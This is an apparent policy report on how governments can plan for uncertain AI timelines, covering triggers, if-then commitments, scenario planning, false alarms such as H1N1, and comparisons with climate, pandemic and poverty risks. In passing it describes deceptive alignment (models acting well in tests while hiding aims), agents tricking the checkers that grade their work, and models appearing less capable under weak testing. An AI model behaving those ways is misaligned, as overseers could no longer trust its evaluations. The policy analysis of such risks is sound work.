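Loss of control may give the least warning. A model might behave well in tests because it is hiding different aims, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment. The 2025 safety report warns that if this is common and progress is extremely rapid, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to solve the technical problems and build the necessary expertise. In that case, forums might not have the evidence to justify a policy until the harm occurs.

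Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that people can also demand evidence to delay action. They cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which calls for evidence-based policy helped play down the urgency and protect the industries. Both cases show that people who ask for more evidence may have an interest in not finding it. But because the warnings turned out to be right in both, the cases can't be used to estimate how often early warnings about a new technology are right.

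They propose making the search for evidence the first aim of regulation, and list 15 goals for governments that would help people identify, study and debate the risks of AI. Such measures partly avoid the dilemma, because governments learn less by delaying them than by delaying a ban, and so have less reason to wait. A government may learn within two years whether it needs a ban, but if it delays a reporting rule for that long, it loses two years of reports.

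Gathering evidence also has limits. A government that collects reports on a danger but lacks the power to act on them may still respond too late. A reporting rule might help it recognise a problem sooner without shortening the time needed to pass a law and bring it into force.

### Whether effort matters most if timelines are short

Some people working to reduce AI risk plan for AGI to arrive earlier than they expect, because they think their work would make more difference if AGI came soon. The difference work would make if a given timeline is correct is often called that timeline's leverage. Someone who gives a short timeline a 20% chance and a long one an 80% chance should still prepare for the short one if the same effort would achieve more than four times as much there.

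Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists several reasons why it might make sense to plan for an early arrival of AGI. If AGI came early, fewer people would have time to work on its risks, so each person's work would matter more. It is also easier to plan well for a world that still resembles today's. People who think catastrophe is unlikely overall may still think that most of the risk lies in an unusually early arrival. Finally, people who wrongly prepare for an early date have time to change their plans, while people who wrongly prepare for a late one do not.

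Other considerations favour focusing on longer timelines. Careers, research fields and political movements grow over time, and some international agreements require many steps that governments must take in sequence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, observes that the effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources in 2035 would be two to six times those in 2027.

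MacAskill and Taylor also ask how good the future would be if humanity kept control of AI. They estimate that it would be 30% to 50% better if AI automated AI research by 2035 instead of by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. Lowering the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point on the later timeline would then be as valuable as lowering it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on the earlier one. They conclude that experienced researchers and officials should probably focus on shorter timelines, while funders have more leverage on somewhat longer ones. They describe the note as rough, and the values they assign to different futures are guesses that others could reasonably reject.

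Much of this reasoning applies less well to governments than to the individuals and charities it was written for. A charity may do the most good by working on problems that others neglect. The UN cannot treat neglect the same way, since governments' failure to deal with a global problem may be the main reason it is neglected. A forum of 193 states is also poorly suited to emergencies inside an AI company, and better suited to slow agreements that need wide consent. It may have the most influence if transformative AI arrives late enough for those agreements to take effect, even if a national testing institute should concentrate on the next two years.

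Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived. A forum that adopted this rule would still have to choose a forecast. The overall chance reaches 30% in about 2044 if we draw a straight line between the panel's estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. For Anna, the date would be about 2034.

Toby Ord thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival of AGI than its probability alone would suggest, because that is when they would be least ready. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he calls this hedging and distinguishes it from betting that AGI will come early. A government that hedges still funds research and training whose benefits will come in the 2040s. Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may have slipped from hedging into betting.

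### Whether good policies depend on timelines

Some campaigners and officials consider the debate about dates a distraction, because they think the right policies are the same whenever AGI arrives. About 80 people from government, industry and research discussed this at the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they strongly agreed on "no-regrets" measures, such as testing AI independently and improving the government's technical knowledge. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, co-organised and funded the event, but the measures are fairly uncontroversial.

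In the formula, these policies have a benefit so large compared with their cost that starting now is worthwhile under every credible forecast. For many other policies, the case for starting now depends on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish measures that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense if the timeline is short, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers makes sense if it is long. Even on a long timeline, they note, a government needs years to build the retraining programmes and unemployment insurance that it would later expand.

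Whether to pause development of the most capable models is harder to decide without a forecast. The benefits and drawbacks of a pause depend on how long it lasts, and the benefits also depend on how far away AGI is. If AGI is two years away, a one-year pause could increase the time available for preparation by half. If it is 30 years away, the same pause would add about 3%, while people would wait a year longer for better medicines or cheaper services. Supporters often say that a pause would be a good idea on any timeline, because the case for it does not depend on exactly how capable AI has become. Someone who thinks today's models are already dangerous could reasonably support a pause regardless of when they expect AGI.

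Even measures that are sensible on every timeline compete for the same staff and money, so a forecast can still affect how much each one gets. A ministry with ten AI specialists might have all of them test models if it expects AGI by 2028, but assign half to training new specialists if it expects AGI in the 2040s.

### Whether unreliable forecasts should count

Participants at the Capitol event also noted that past forecasts had been unreliable, and some warned against basing policy on any single one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further and attributes many changes in company leaders' timelines to funding cycles and competition. If AGI always seems close, companies can use the prospect to ask for fast investment and light regulation. Not every forecast fits this explanation. Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, one of the paper's own examples,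 long predates the current investment boom, although Legg had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

Officials who wait because forecasts are unreliable are still making an implicit forecast. If a policy's benefit is 20 times the extra cost of starting now, waiting two years makes sense only if the chance that transformative AI arrives in the critical period is below 5%, so they are assuming that it is. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

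Doubts about a forecast are a reason to give it less weight. In the original example, waiting raises the chance of being too late by 20 points under the short forecast and 4 points under the long one. A government that finds both equally credible can use the average, 12 points, and should start now if the benefit is more than about 8 times the cost. If it suspects that the short forecast is mostly marketing and gives it only a 10% weight, the average falls to 5.6 points and the required multiple more than doubles, to about 18. The average is still above the long forecast's 4 points, so even a small chance that the short forecast is right has some effect on the decision.

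A government has to choose the weights in this calculation itself, and two honest officials could choose very different ones. They can at least check whether their disagreement changes the decision. If the benefit is 30 times the cost, they should start now whatever weights they choose. Forecasts are also more useful when officials do not react to every revision, because a government that repeatedly stopped and restarted a four-year programme might never finish it.

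### False alarms and credibility

A warning that turns out to be wrong can make people less willing to listen to the next one. Ord expects this to happen in 2027, because many people remember *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year. The problem arises even when a forecaster is careful. Ord cites a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, which predates his team's November forecasts, for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of it happening by then was 27%. By that distribution, anyone who gave 2028 as the date had a 73% chance of seeming wrong.

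The influenza pandemic of 2009 is probably the best-known case of an international body facing this accusation. On 11 June, the World Health Organization declared a new strain of H1N1 influenza a pandemic. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated roughly 6 million people and cancelled more than half the order. Most people who caught the virus recovered without treatment, and laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths worldwide.

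In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Critics pointed out that some of the WHO's advisers had links to vaccine manufacturers and that it had kept the names of its emergency committee secret. The WHO had also recently removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from a description of pandemics on its website, which some saw as lowering the standard for a pandemic.

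The WHO's defenders had good answers to much of this criticism. Its pandemic phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how deadly it was, and the WHO described the pandemic as moderate on the day it made the declaration. An independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence in 2011 of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, though it criticised the secrecy and the lack of a clear measure of severity. The death toll was also higher than the confirmed cases suggested. Researchers led by Fatimah Dawood later estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people had died in the first year, most of them under 65.

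Another part of the defence is that manufacturers needed several months to produce a vaccine, so governments had to order it before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be. In the United States, the autumn wave peaked in late October, while doses were still scarce. A government that had waited for proof of severity would have received its vaccine even later. France still bought too much. It could have ordered fewer doses or negotiated cheaper cancellation terms.

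AI forecasters and forums face a communication problem like the WHO's. "Pandemic" described the spread of a disease, but many people took it as a claim about deadliness. Similarly, people often mistake a median forecast for a promise. A forum can reduce the damage by publishing the probability along with its decision. If it says it is preparing for an event with a 10% chance of happening within three years, many people will still call the warning false if the event doesn't happen in that time, even though that would be unfair. A forum that repeats such warnings will need other results to show for its preparations.

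The severity of H1N1 became clear within about a year, so the WHO and its critics could settle most of the facts. But a forecast that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year could be right even if the technology didn't arrive for a decade, and people might stop believing the forecast long before then.

Fear of another false alarm can also make an institution too cautious. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the WHO waited until 8 August to declare an international emergency, more than four months after laboratories confirmed the outbreak in Guinea. This time critics said it had acted too late, and some suspected that the criticism it received over H1N1 was part of the reason.

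## Planning without a date: triggers, scenarios and early preparation

The World Health Organization had to decide in the middle of each outbreak whether to declare an emergency, and critics attacked it for acting too soon in 2009 and too late in 2014. Governments can debate much of the question of when to act before a crisis. They can agree on an event that will trigger a response, test their plans against several possible futures, or start building the staff and institutions they will probably need regardless of when transformative AI arrives. None of this requires them to predict the year it will arrive, but they still need some forecasting.

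### How a trigger works

A trigger is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that sets off a prepared policy response. Humanitarian organisations use triggers for floods, cyclones and cold waves, partly because warnings alone have often not led to action.

Forecasters gave 11 months of warning before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. During several months of urgent warnings, donors supplied only 47% of the money aid agencies had asked for. Within two months of the famine declaration, funding exceeded the original request, but conditions had worsened so much that the agencies needed nearly twice as much. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) lists several reasons for such delays. Donors argue about the best response and dislike paying for a disaster that may not happen. Officials fear blame for acting "in vain", and often nobody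 is clearly responsible for acting on a warning.

Forecast-based financing settles these matters in advance, in four steps:

1. Choose an indicator, such as the forecast probability of extreme rainfall.
2. Set the threshold at which to act.
3. Agree on the response and set aside the money for it.
4. Name the people who will declare that the forecast has reached the threshold and carry out the response.

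The Red Cross writes these decisions into an Early Action Protocol. German Red Cross' *What is Forecast-based Financing?* explains that the protocol gives everyone involved a defined role. Funding is then automatic, according to PreventionWeb's *Forecast-based Financing practitioners manual*. In Peru, a protocol for cold waves gives the Red Cross five days to help 625 households of alpaca herders. The IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, puts the budget at 249,800 Swiss francs, or about 400 per household. The budget includes veterinary kits, materials for animal shelters and warm clothes for young children.

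Setting the threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept. In a British trial of flood warnings, flooding followed nine of 36 advisories, so the share of correct alarms was:

hits / (hits + false alarms) = 9 / 36 = 25%

If responders had acted on every advisory, an action would have saved money on average only if it prevented damage worth more than four times its cost whenever a flood came. A practice drill might easily meet that threshold, but an evacuation might not. In 1995 the Dutch authorities evacuated about 200,000 people from areas protected by dykes, and the dykes held. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore match each action to the probability of the disaster and the time available.

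Planning around triggers works well for weather because forecasters can compare many past warnings with what happened next. No comparable record exists for transformative AI. A government can still use an AI system's measured abilities as an indicator, but it has to rely on judgement to decide which level of ability is dangerous.

### If-then commitments for AI

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes how triggers can be applied to AI. A company or regulator promises to require certain safeguards if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not in place. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023.

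Karnofsky's main example of what he calls a tripwire capability is the ability to guide a malicious person without expert knowledge through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer of a model with this capability could release it only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting such help. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not release or even keep the model. In December 2024, he sketched other possible tripwires (Karnofsky, 2024).

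The arrangement can appeal to people who disagree about timelines. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect little more than regular tests in the meantime. They still have to agree on what counts as having the capability, which is difficult.

The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and an AI model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no AI. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could have novices work with a harmless substitute, but this would be slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future AI, find out where novices need the most help, and turn the conversations into quick tests. Most tests are simpler still, with questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but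 one that passes may or may not have it.

Developers can allow for this with a safety buffer, acting when a model seems close to the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. The size of the buffer depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of work. The next table shows the horizon at which a government would have to start its response to finish in time.

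| Time horizon doubles every | Response takes 12 months | Response takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 hours | 65 hours |
| 4 months | 21 hours | 84 hours |
| 7 months | 51 hours | 112 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview had already passed the lowest of these thresholds in March 2026, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. A government that needed 12 months to respond and assumed that time horizons double every seven months would probably have waited. At least where the response takes a long time, planners who use triggers therefore have to forecast the pace of progress instead of the date. The pace is easier to check, but it can change, as METR's report on Anthropic suggests.

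### A trigger based on AI research

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider plans based on long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. A rapid rise in the automated share of research could give governments warning of an intelligence explosion before its effects reached the rest of the economy.

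The figure depends on what a company counts. AI wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, so by that measure the company is well past 50%. But in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. By that measure, the company was about halfway to the threshold. Neither figure quite matches what Sarma and colleagues had in mind, since a model can write most of the code while people choose every experiment. A forum that adopted a 50% trigger without defining "AI research" could spend months arguing over whether AI had reached it.

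Sarma and colleagues point out that a high share also would not prove that progress was speeding up, since research may be getting harder at the same time. It would make sense to combine the share of research with a measure of progress, such as growth in scores on tests the company does not control.

### Where triggers fail

AI tests quickly become less informative. MMLU, introduced in 2020, was meant to be a difficult test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 answered about 43% of the questions correctly, compared with about 90% for human experts. Three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them. GPT-4 could also guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which raised suspicions that the questions had been in its training data. A government that had chosen "expert level on MMLU"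 as a trigger in 2020 would have had to respond in about 2023, without knowing whether the model had expert knowledge or had seen the questions in training.

Sarma and colleagues recommend replacing test questions regularly and keeping some of them secret. This makes cheating harder but can make a fixed threshold less meaningful, because 80% on this year's questions may not reflect the same ability as 80% on last year's.

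Companies also have too much control over the measurements. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions before it announced its own score. Both companies benefited from high scores, but a company might prefer a low score if a high one led to a costly delay. It could get a low score without falsifying anything, because a model can seem less capable when its testers do not try hard to bring out its abilities.

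The share of research done by AI is even harder to check. The best evidence is in companies' internal records, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% figure. Companies may want to exaggerate the share to investors and play it down to regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share the data with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium.

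Companies can also change a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change is reasonable to the extent that a pause by one company may do little good if a less careful rival continues. But companies are also most tempted to skip a pause when competition is close, so the new policy weakens the commitment when it is most needed.

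OpenAI's 2024 framework allowed further development of a model only if safeguards kept its risk below "critical". In September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities, and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. This would not necessarily have broken the 2024 rule, which applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. According to Axios, OpenAI also limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so the threshold had some effect. But OpenAI itself chose the threshold, measured the model and decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

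An outside body could do some of this, but none has the authority to declare that AI has crossed a threshold and to set off a response. METR's Ajeya Cotra can say that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own policy, but the company makes the official assessment. The UN's scientific panel can only advise, and any permanent member could veto a binding response by the Security Council. National governments have a better chance of making a trigger work, because they can pass laws giving a regulator access to companies' records and the power to act.

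*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the conditions for pausing AI development that people might have written in 2020. One is that AI appears to behave deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. According to the post, AI has now met or nearly met all the conditions, so companies should pause as if they had committed to do so in 2020. But someone who writes the list afterwards can choose conditions that AI has already met, which weakens the argument. Still, behaviour that once sounded alarming can seem ordinary by the time it appears.

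Sarma and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same pattern. AI has passed professional exams and tests that were supposed to last, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. They therefore warn against "trip wires" with automatic responses, because people cannot foresee what a milestone will mean or which response will be appropriate. They would instead use indicators to structure regular reviews.

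A review is more flexible, but it brings back the delay that forecast-based financing was designed to avoid. Governments could divide the response as disaster agencies do. Crossing a threshold could automatically require extra tests, reports to a regulator and a meeting of ministers within a week. These steps are inexpensive enough that governments could accept a false alarm. At the meeting, ministers would decide whether to take expensive measures, such as halting a model's development.

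### Testing a policy against several futures

A scenario describes one way events might unfold. Planners write several scenarios that differ in important respects and ask how a policy would perform in each. They do this to find policies that would do reasonably well in most scenarios, and to identify those that would work only in a particular one.

Sarma and colleagues note that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AGI, they recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, including some with very short timelines. They also link different views of what AGI requires to different policies. People who think current methods are enough expect AGI by the early 2030s and have reason to invest urgently in safety. Those who think it needs some new ideas expect it in the mid-2030s or 2040s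 and can build capacity more steadily. Those who think it needs an entirely new approach expect it in the 2050s or later and worry more about preparing too much.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The think tank built them around two questions: whether AI research by AI leads to rapid progress, and whether one dominant developer or several competitors control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two possible endings.

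In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest in giant data centres. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, attempts one last enormous training run. In one ending, "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains and AI stocks collapse, but cheap, useful AI continues to spread. In another, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, but a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking.

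"Big AI" follows a few companies whose agents become essential to daily life and work. After a series of deepfake crises, the United States moves towards restricting freely available models, which helps the largest companies. One ending, "Silicon blackmail", is about what would happen if those companies became too powerful even for governments to challenge.

The table applies three policies to these endings. The judgements are rough and only illustrate the method.

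| Policy | A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem | Silicon blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public data centres | Partly wasted | Little help against hacking | Useful alternative to the dominant companies |
| Ban on releasing powerful models for download | Blocks useful local AI | Helpful if in force before the release | Strengthens the dominant companies |
| Better defences against hacking | Some benefit | Large benefit | Some benefit |

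Better defences are worth starting now because they help in every scenario. A ban on releasing downloadable models could prevent serious harm in one scenario but make another worse. A government might therefore draft the ban without passing it, and agree on what evidence would justify passing it, such as tests showing that outsiders can easily remove a model's safeguards. It would have to act before the model's release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

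Planners can also test a policy by asking officials to respond to a scenario as it unfolds. RAND ran a series of "Day After" exercises about AGI. In one about a robot insurgency, participants wanted a detailed response plan already in place before the crisis, more resilient infrastructure and the ability to analyse AI and cyber threats quickly (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In another, some participants thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they favoured an aggressive response that would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A written strategy might not have exposed that problem, because its writers could assume that the government would act in time.

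Scenarios have their own weaknesses. They do not usually include probabilities, so a government can learn that a policy fails in one future without learning how likely that future is. The results also depend on which futures are chosen. The Centre for Future Generations considers undisruptive futures unlikely and offers no business-as-usual scenario, which Narayanan and Kapoor might consider a serious omission. The Centre's account of its methods cites a literature review that found no standard framework for this kind of work.

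Scenarios can also become outdated. In "Plateau", AI progress has slowed markedly by late 2026, but METR's November measurements do not support this. A plateau could still come later, but planners who keep using the scenario should move its dates and reconsider what would cause it.

### Preparing before the evidence arrives

Preparation means building capacity before a trigger or crisis makes the need obvious. In their study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues consider AGI between 2030 and 2040 plausible enough for European policymakers to plan for, though they do not call it likely.

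Their window of 2030 to 2040 is better used as a planning assumption than as a prediction, because the 2023 Epoch AI review they cite does not place most of the probability inside it. The review combined forecasts of transformative AI or AGI. Formal models gave an 8% chance by 2030 and 27% by 2050, while forecasts based on judgement gave 25% and 57%. If the chance rose steadily between those years, only about 10% to 16% of the total probability would fall within the window. The review is old, and many forecasts have since moved to earlier dates.

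Negele and colleagues also looked for obstacles in data, computing power and algorithms that might make AGI implausible in that period, and found no single clear barrier. AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity, but companies were already reopening nuclear plants and using mobile gas generators. The researchers acknowledge that AGI might still require several conceptual breakthroughs and take much longer.

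It finds Europe poorly prepared either way. European AI models were about six to twelve months behind the best, and Europe had only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. The EU's AI Office also had fewer resources and a less focused mandate for tracking the most advanced systems than Britain's equivalent institute.

Yet Negele and colleagues mainly recommend another report. They want the President of the European Commission to appoint an author with high political standing and technical credibility to deliver an "AGI Preparedness Report" within about six months and present it to the European Council. The report would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable.

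They give three reasons for not recommending immediate measures. Mistakes would be expensive, since hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if AI methods changed, and Europe might have little time to try again. AGI would affect economic, social, foreign and security policy together, so separate measures could conflict. The right measures also depend on technical details. For example, the move to models that think for longer before answering could change both the data centres Europe needs and the rules it should write.

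These are good reasons to study very large investments first, but weaker reasons to delay small, reversible steps, such as hiring more technical staff for the AI Office, which would be useful under almost any strategy the report might propose. The six months also matter more on shorter timelines. If von der Leyen had commissioned the report when Negele and colleagues published their study in December 2025, it could have been ready five months before the Dublin meeting. If she had commissioned it in Dublin, writing it would have taken a third of Christiano's 18 months.

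### Speed, cost and manipulation

| Approach | Speed when AI advances | Cost beforehand | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Fast if the law, money and authority already exist | Low for tests, higher if money is set aside | Weak if companies supply the measurements |
| Scenarios | No faster unless they lead to a plan | Low | Moderate: no score to distort, but planners choose the futures |
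| Early preparation | Fast for capacity that already exists | Low for a report, high for staff and infrastructure | Strong against distorted tests, weaker against lobbying for funds |

Triggers can produce the fastest response, but they are the easiest to manipulate. Scenarios are cheap and do not depend on a company's test results, although a data-centre company could lobby for a scenario in which Europe needs more data centres. Preparation costs the most if it includes permanent staff and infrastructure, but these also bring benefits before AGI arrives.

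Each approach works better alongside the others. Suppose preparation shortens a government's response from 12 months to four. In the earlier example with a four-month doubling time, the government could then wait until AI reached 84 hours instead of 21 before acting. Waiting longer would give it more evidence and reduce the risk of a false alarm. The government would also have less reason to argue about small changes in the forecast.

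The most serious objection to preparation is that it can replace action. Commissioning a study lets a leader appear to respond while postponing difficult decisions, and companies that oppose regulation may welcome the delay. Negele and colleagues model their proposal on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That report had a powerful author and the Commission President's support, but a year later the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations (11.2%).

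Negele and colleagues acknowledge this record but think Draghi's report still changed the debate and made inaction harder to defend. They want the new report to specify who should carry out each measure and by when. That would make failure easier to see, but a named official without money or legal power could still do little. The Red Cross protocols go further by settling the funding before the warning comes. When it commissions the report, the European Council could similarly decide how much money will be available for the first measures and when leaders will vote on the rest.

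## How near-term AI risk compares with climate change, pandemics, war and poverty

If EU leaders set money aside for AI preparedness, they cannot spend it on flood defences, vaccines or Ukraine. Whether that is a good choice depends on how near-term AI risk compares with other problems in how much is at stake and how soon governments need to act.

### Importance and urgency

A problem's importance is how much is at stake, while its urgency depends on how soon people must act to make a difference. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid that would destroy a continent in 2086, and deflecting it would take 15 years. The problem would be enormously important, but governments could wait until 2071 to start. A cracked dam above a village threatens far fewer people, but somebody has to act today.

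A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is mainly evidence about how urgently governments need to act, since the number of people AI could harm is about the same whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and bring into force, governments that expect such AI in 2050 can start in 2040, while those that expect it in 2030 are already too late.

Timelines can still affect importance to some extent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey of the institute's expert panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists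 on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Speed may not explain the whole difference, since a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between companies.

Climate change also has a deadline. At the start of 2026, the world could emit about 170 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, according to the Global Carbon Project. That is about four years of emissions at the current rate, so the limit would be reached before AGI arrives in most forecasts. Later cuts would still help, because each further fraction of a degree does more damage.

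A short timeline makes AI urgent without making pandemics, nuclear war or extreme poverty less urgent. A pandemic or nuclear war could start in any year. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 has about a 2% chance of starting each year, or 18% over a decade. Extreme poverty has no single deadline, but chances to help are lost every day. UN agencies estimate that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, about 13,000 a day, many from causes that are cheap to prevent.

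### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Charities and funders in the effective altruism movement often compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. In the version that 80,000 Hours uses, the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar would do:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

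The three terms are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. An extra dollar increases a problem's funding by a larger percentage when that funding is small.

Suppose solving problem A would save a million lives, and the world spends $10 billion on it. Solving problem B would save 100,000 lives, and the world spends $100 million on it. Suppose also that doubling the spending on either problem would solve 10% of it. An extra $100 million would then save 1,000 lives if it went to A, where it would raise spending by 1%, and 10,000 if it went to B, where it would double spending. But if doubling the spending on B would solve only 0.5% of it, because nobody knows what to do about it, the extra $100 million would save 500 lives there, and A would be the better choice.

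The table compares the five problems on these three questions. The comparison is only rough because the figures cover different years and kinds of harm.

| Problem | Harm | Resources | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term AI risk | No agreed count, since severe harm is mostly a forecast | About 1,100 full-time safety workers in 2025; no official spending total | Testing and incident reporting, but no proven method of control |
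| Climate change | About 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 | $1.9 trillion of investment in 2023 | Clean energy, flood defences |
| Pandemics | About 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 | No reliable total; an international shortfall of about $10 billion a year in 2022 | Vaccines, disease surveillance |
| Nuclear war | No use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 | No reliable total for reducing the risk | Arms control, inspections, hotlines |
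| Extreme poverty | About 800 million people living on less than $3 a day | $212 billion of official aid of all kinds in 2024 | Vaccines, bed nets, cash payments, economic growth |

The World Health Organization supplied the death tolls for climate change and Covid-19. Its climate projection covers only heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernutrition, so it leaves out storms and any wars that warming might contribute to. The World Bank supplied the poverty figure, the OECD the aid total and the Climate Policy Initiative the climate investment. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the growth of AI safety research, estimated how many people work in the field.

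AI can be compared with the other problems by multiplying a possible death toll by its probability. A tenth of today's population is about 830 million people. At the panel's 2% and 10% chances of a catastrophe that kills at least that share, the expected number of deaths by 2100 is at least 17 million or 83 million, which averages about 220,000 or 1.1 million a year. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. On these forecasts, near-term AI risk is among the world's large problems even without counting future generations. However, the AI figures are averages over possible outcomes, and most likely no catastrophe of this size would happen, whereas malaria causes roughly the same number of deaths every year.

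Scientists understand how nuclear war could cause a catastrophe much better than they understand how AI could. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to cause more than five billion deaths from famine. The weapons already exist, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone will use them. For AI, forecasters must also guess what future systems will be able to do and how they would cause harm.

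Neglectedness is a reason to prioritise AI risk, but a weaker one than the table might suggest. Companies build many solar farms because they expect a profit, so a large part of the $1.9 trillion is not spent for the sake of the climate. AI companies also spend money making their products reliable, and some of that work may reduce severe risks, but they do not publish comparable totals.

Tractability is the hardest to judge. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and change their answers between rounds. The experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. With pragmatic safeguards, only five did, though all 24 still had more than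 a 5% chance. This suggests that many experts think known measures would help, but that is an opinion, and few people have tested these safeguards at scale.

### Where global surveys rank AI

Two large surveys compare AI directly with other problems. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,302 people for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. Of these, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia and 10% in government, and more than half lived in Europe or North America. Those who rated severity scored 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten.

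The United Nations' *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) uses 1,111 responses from February to May 2024, including 83 from representatives of member states. Respondents rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the effects would be. The UN combined the two ratings into a measure of importance. It asked separately when respondents expected each harm.

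| Question | Place of AI | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| WEF: severity over two years | 30th of 33 | Extreme weather 4th, armed conflict 5th, inequality 7th, infectious diseases 27th |
| WEF: severity over ten years | 5th of 33 | Extreme weather 1st, inequality 7th; armed conflict and infectious diseases outside the top ten |
| UN: importance | 17th of 28 | Climate inaction 1st, large-scale war 10th, new pandemic 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th |
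| UN: most often expected in one to seven years | 1st, with 42% | New pandemic 41%, large-scale war 34% |

The UN results show why surveys should ask about importance and urgency separately. Respondents ranked AI in the lower half of risks by importance, but chose it more often than any other risk as one that would do serious harm within one to seven years. Many other harms had already begun; for example, 70% of respondents said that the failure to act on climate change was already causing serious harm.

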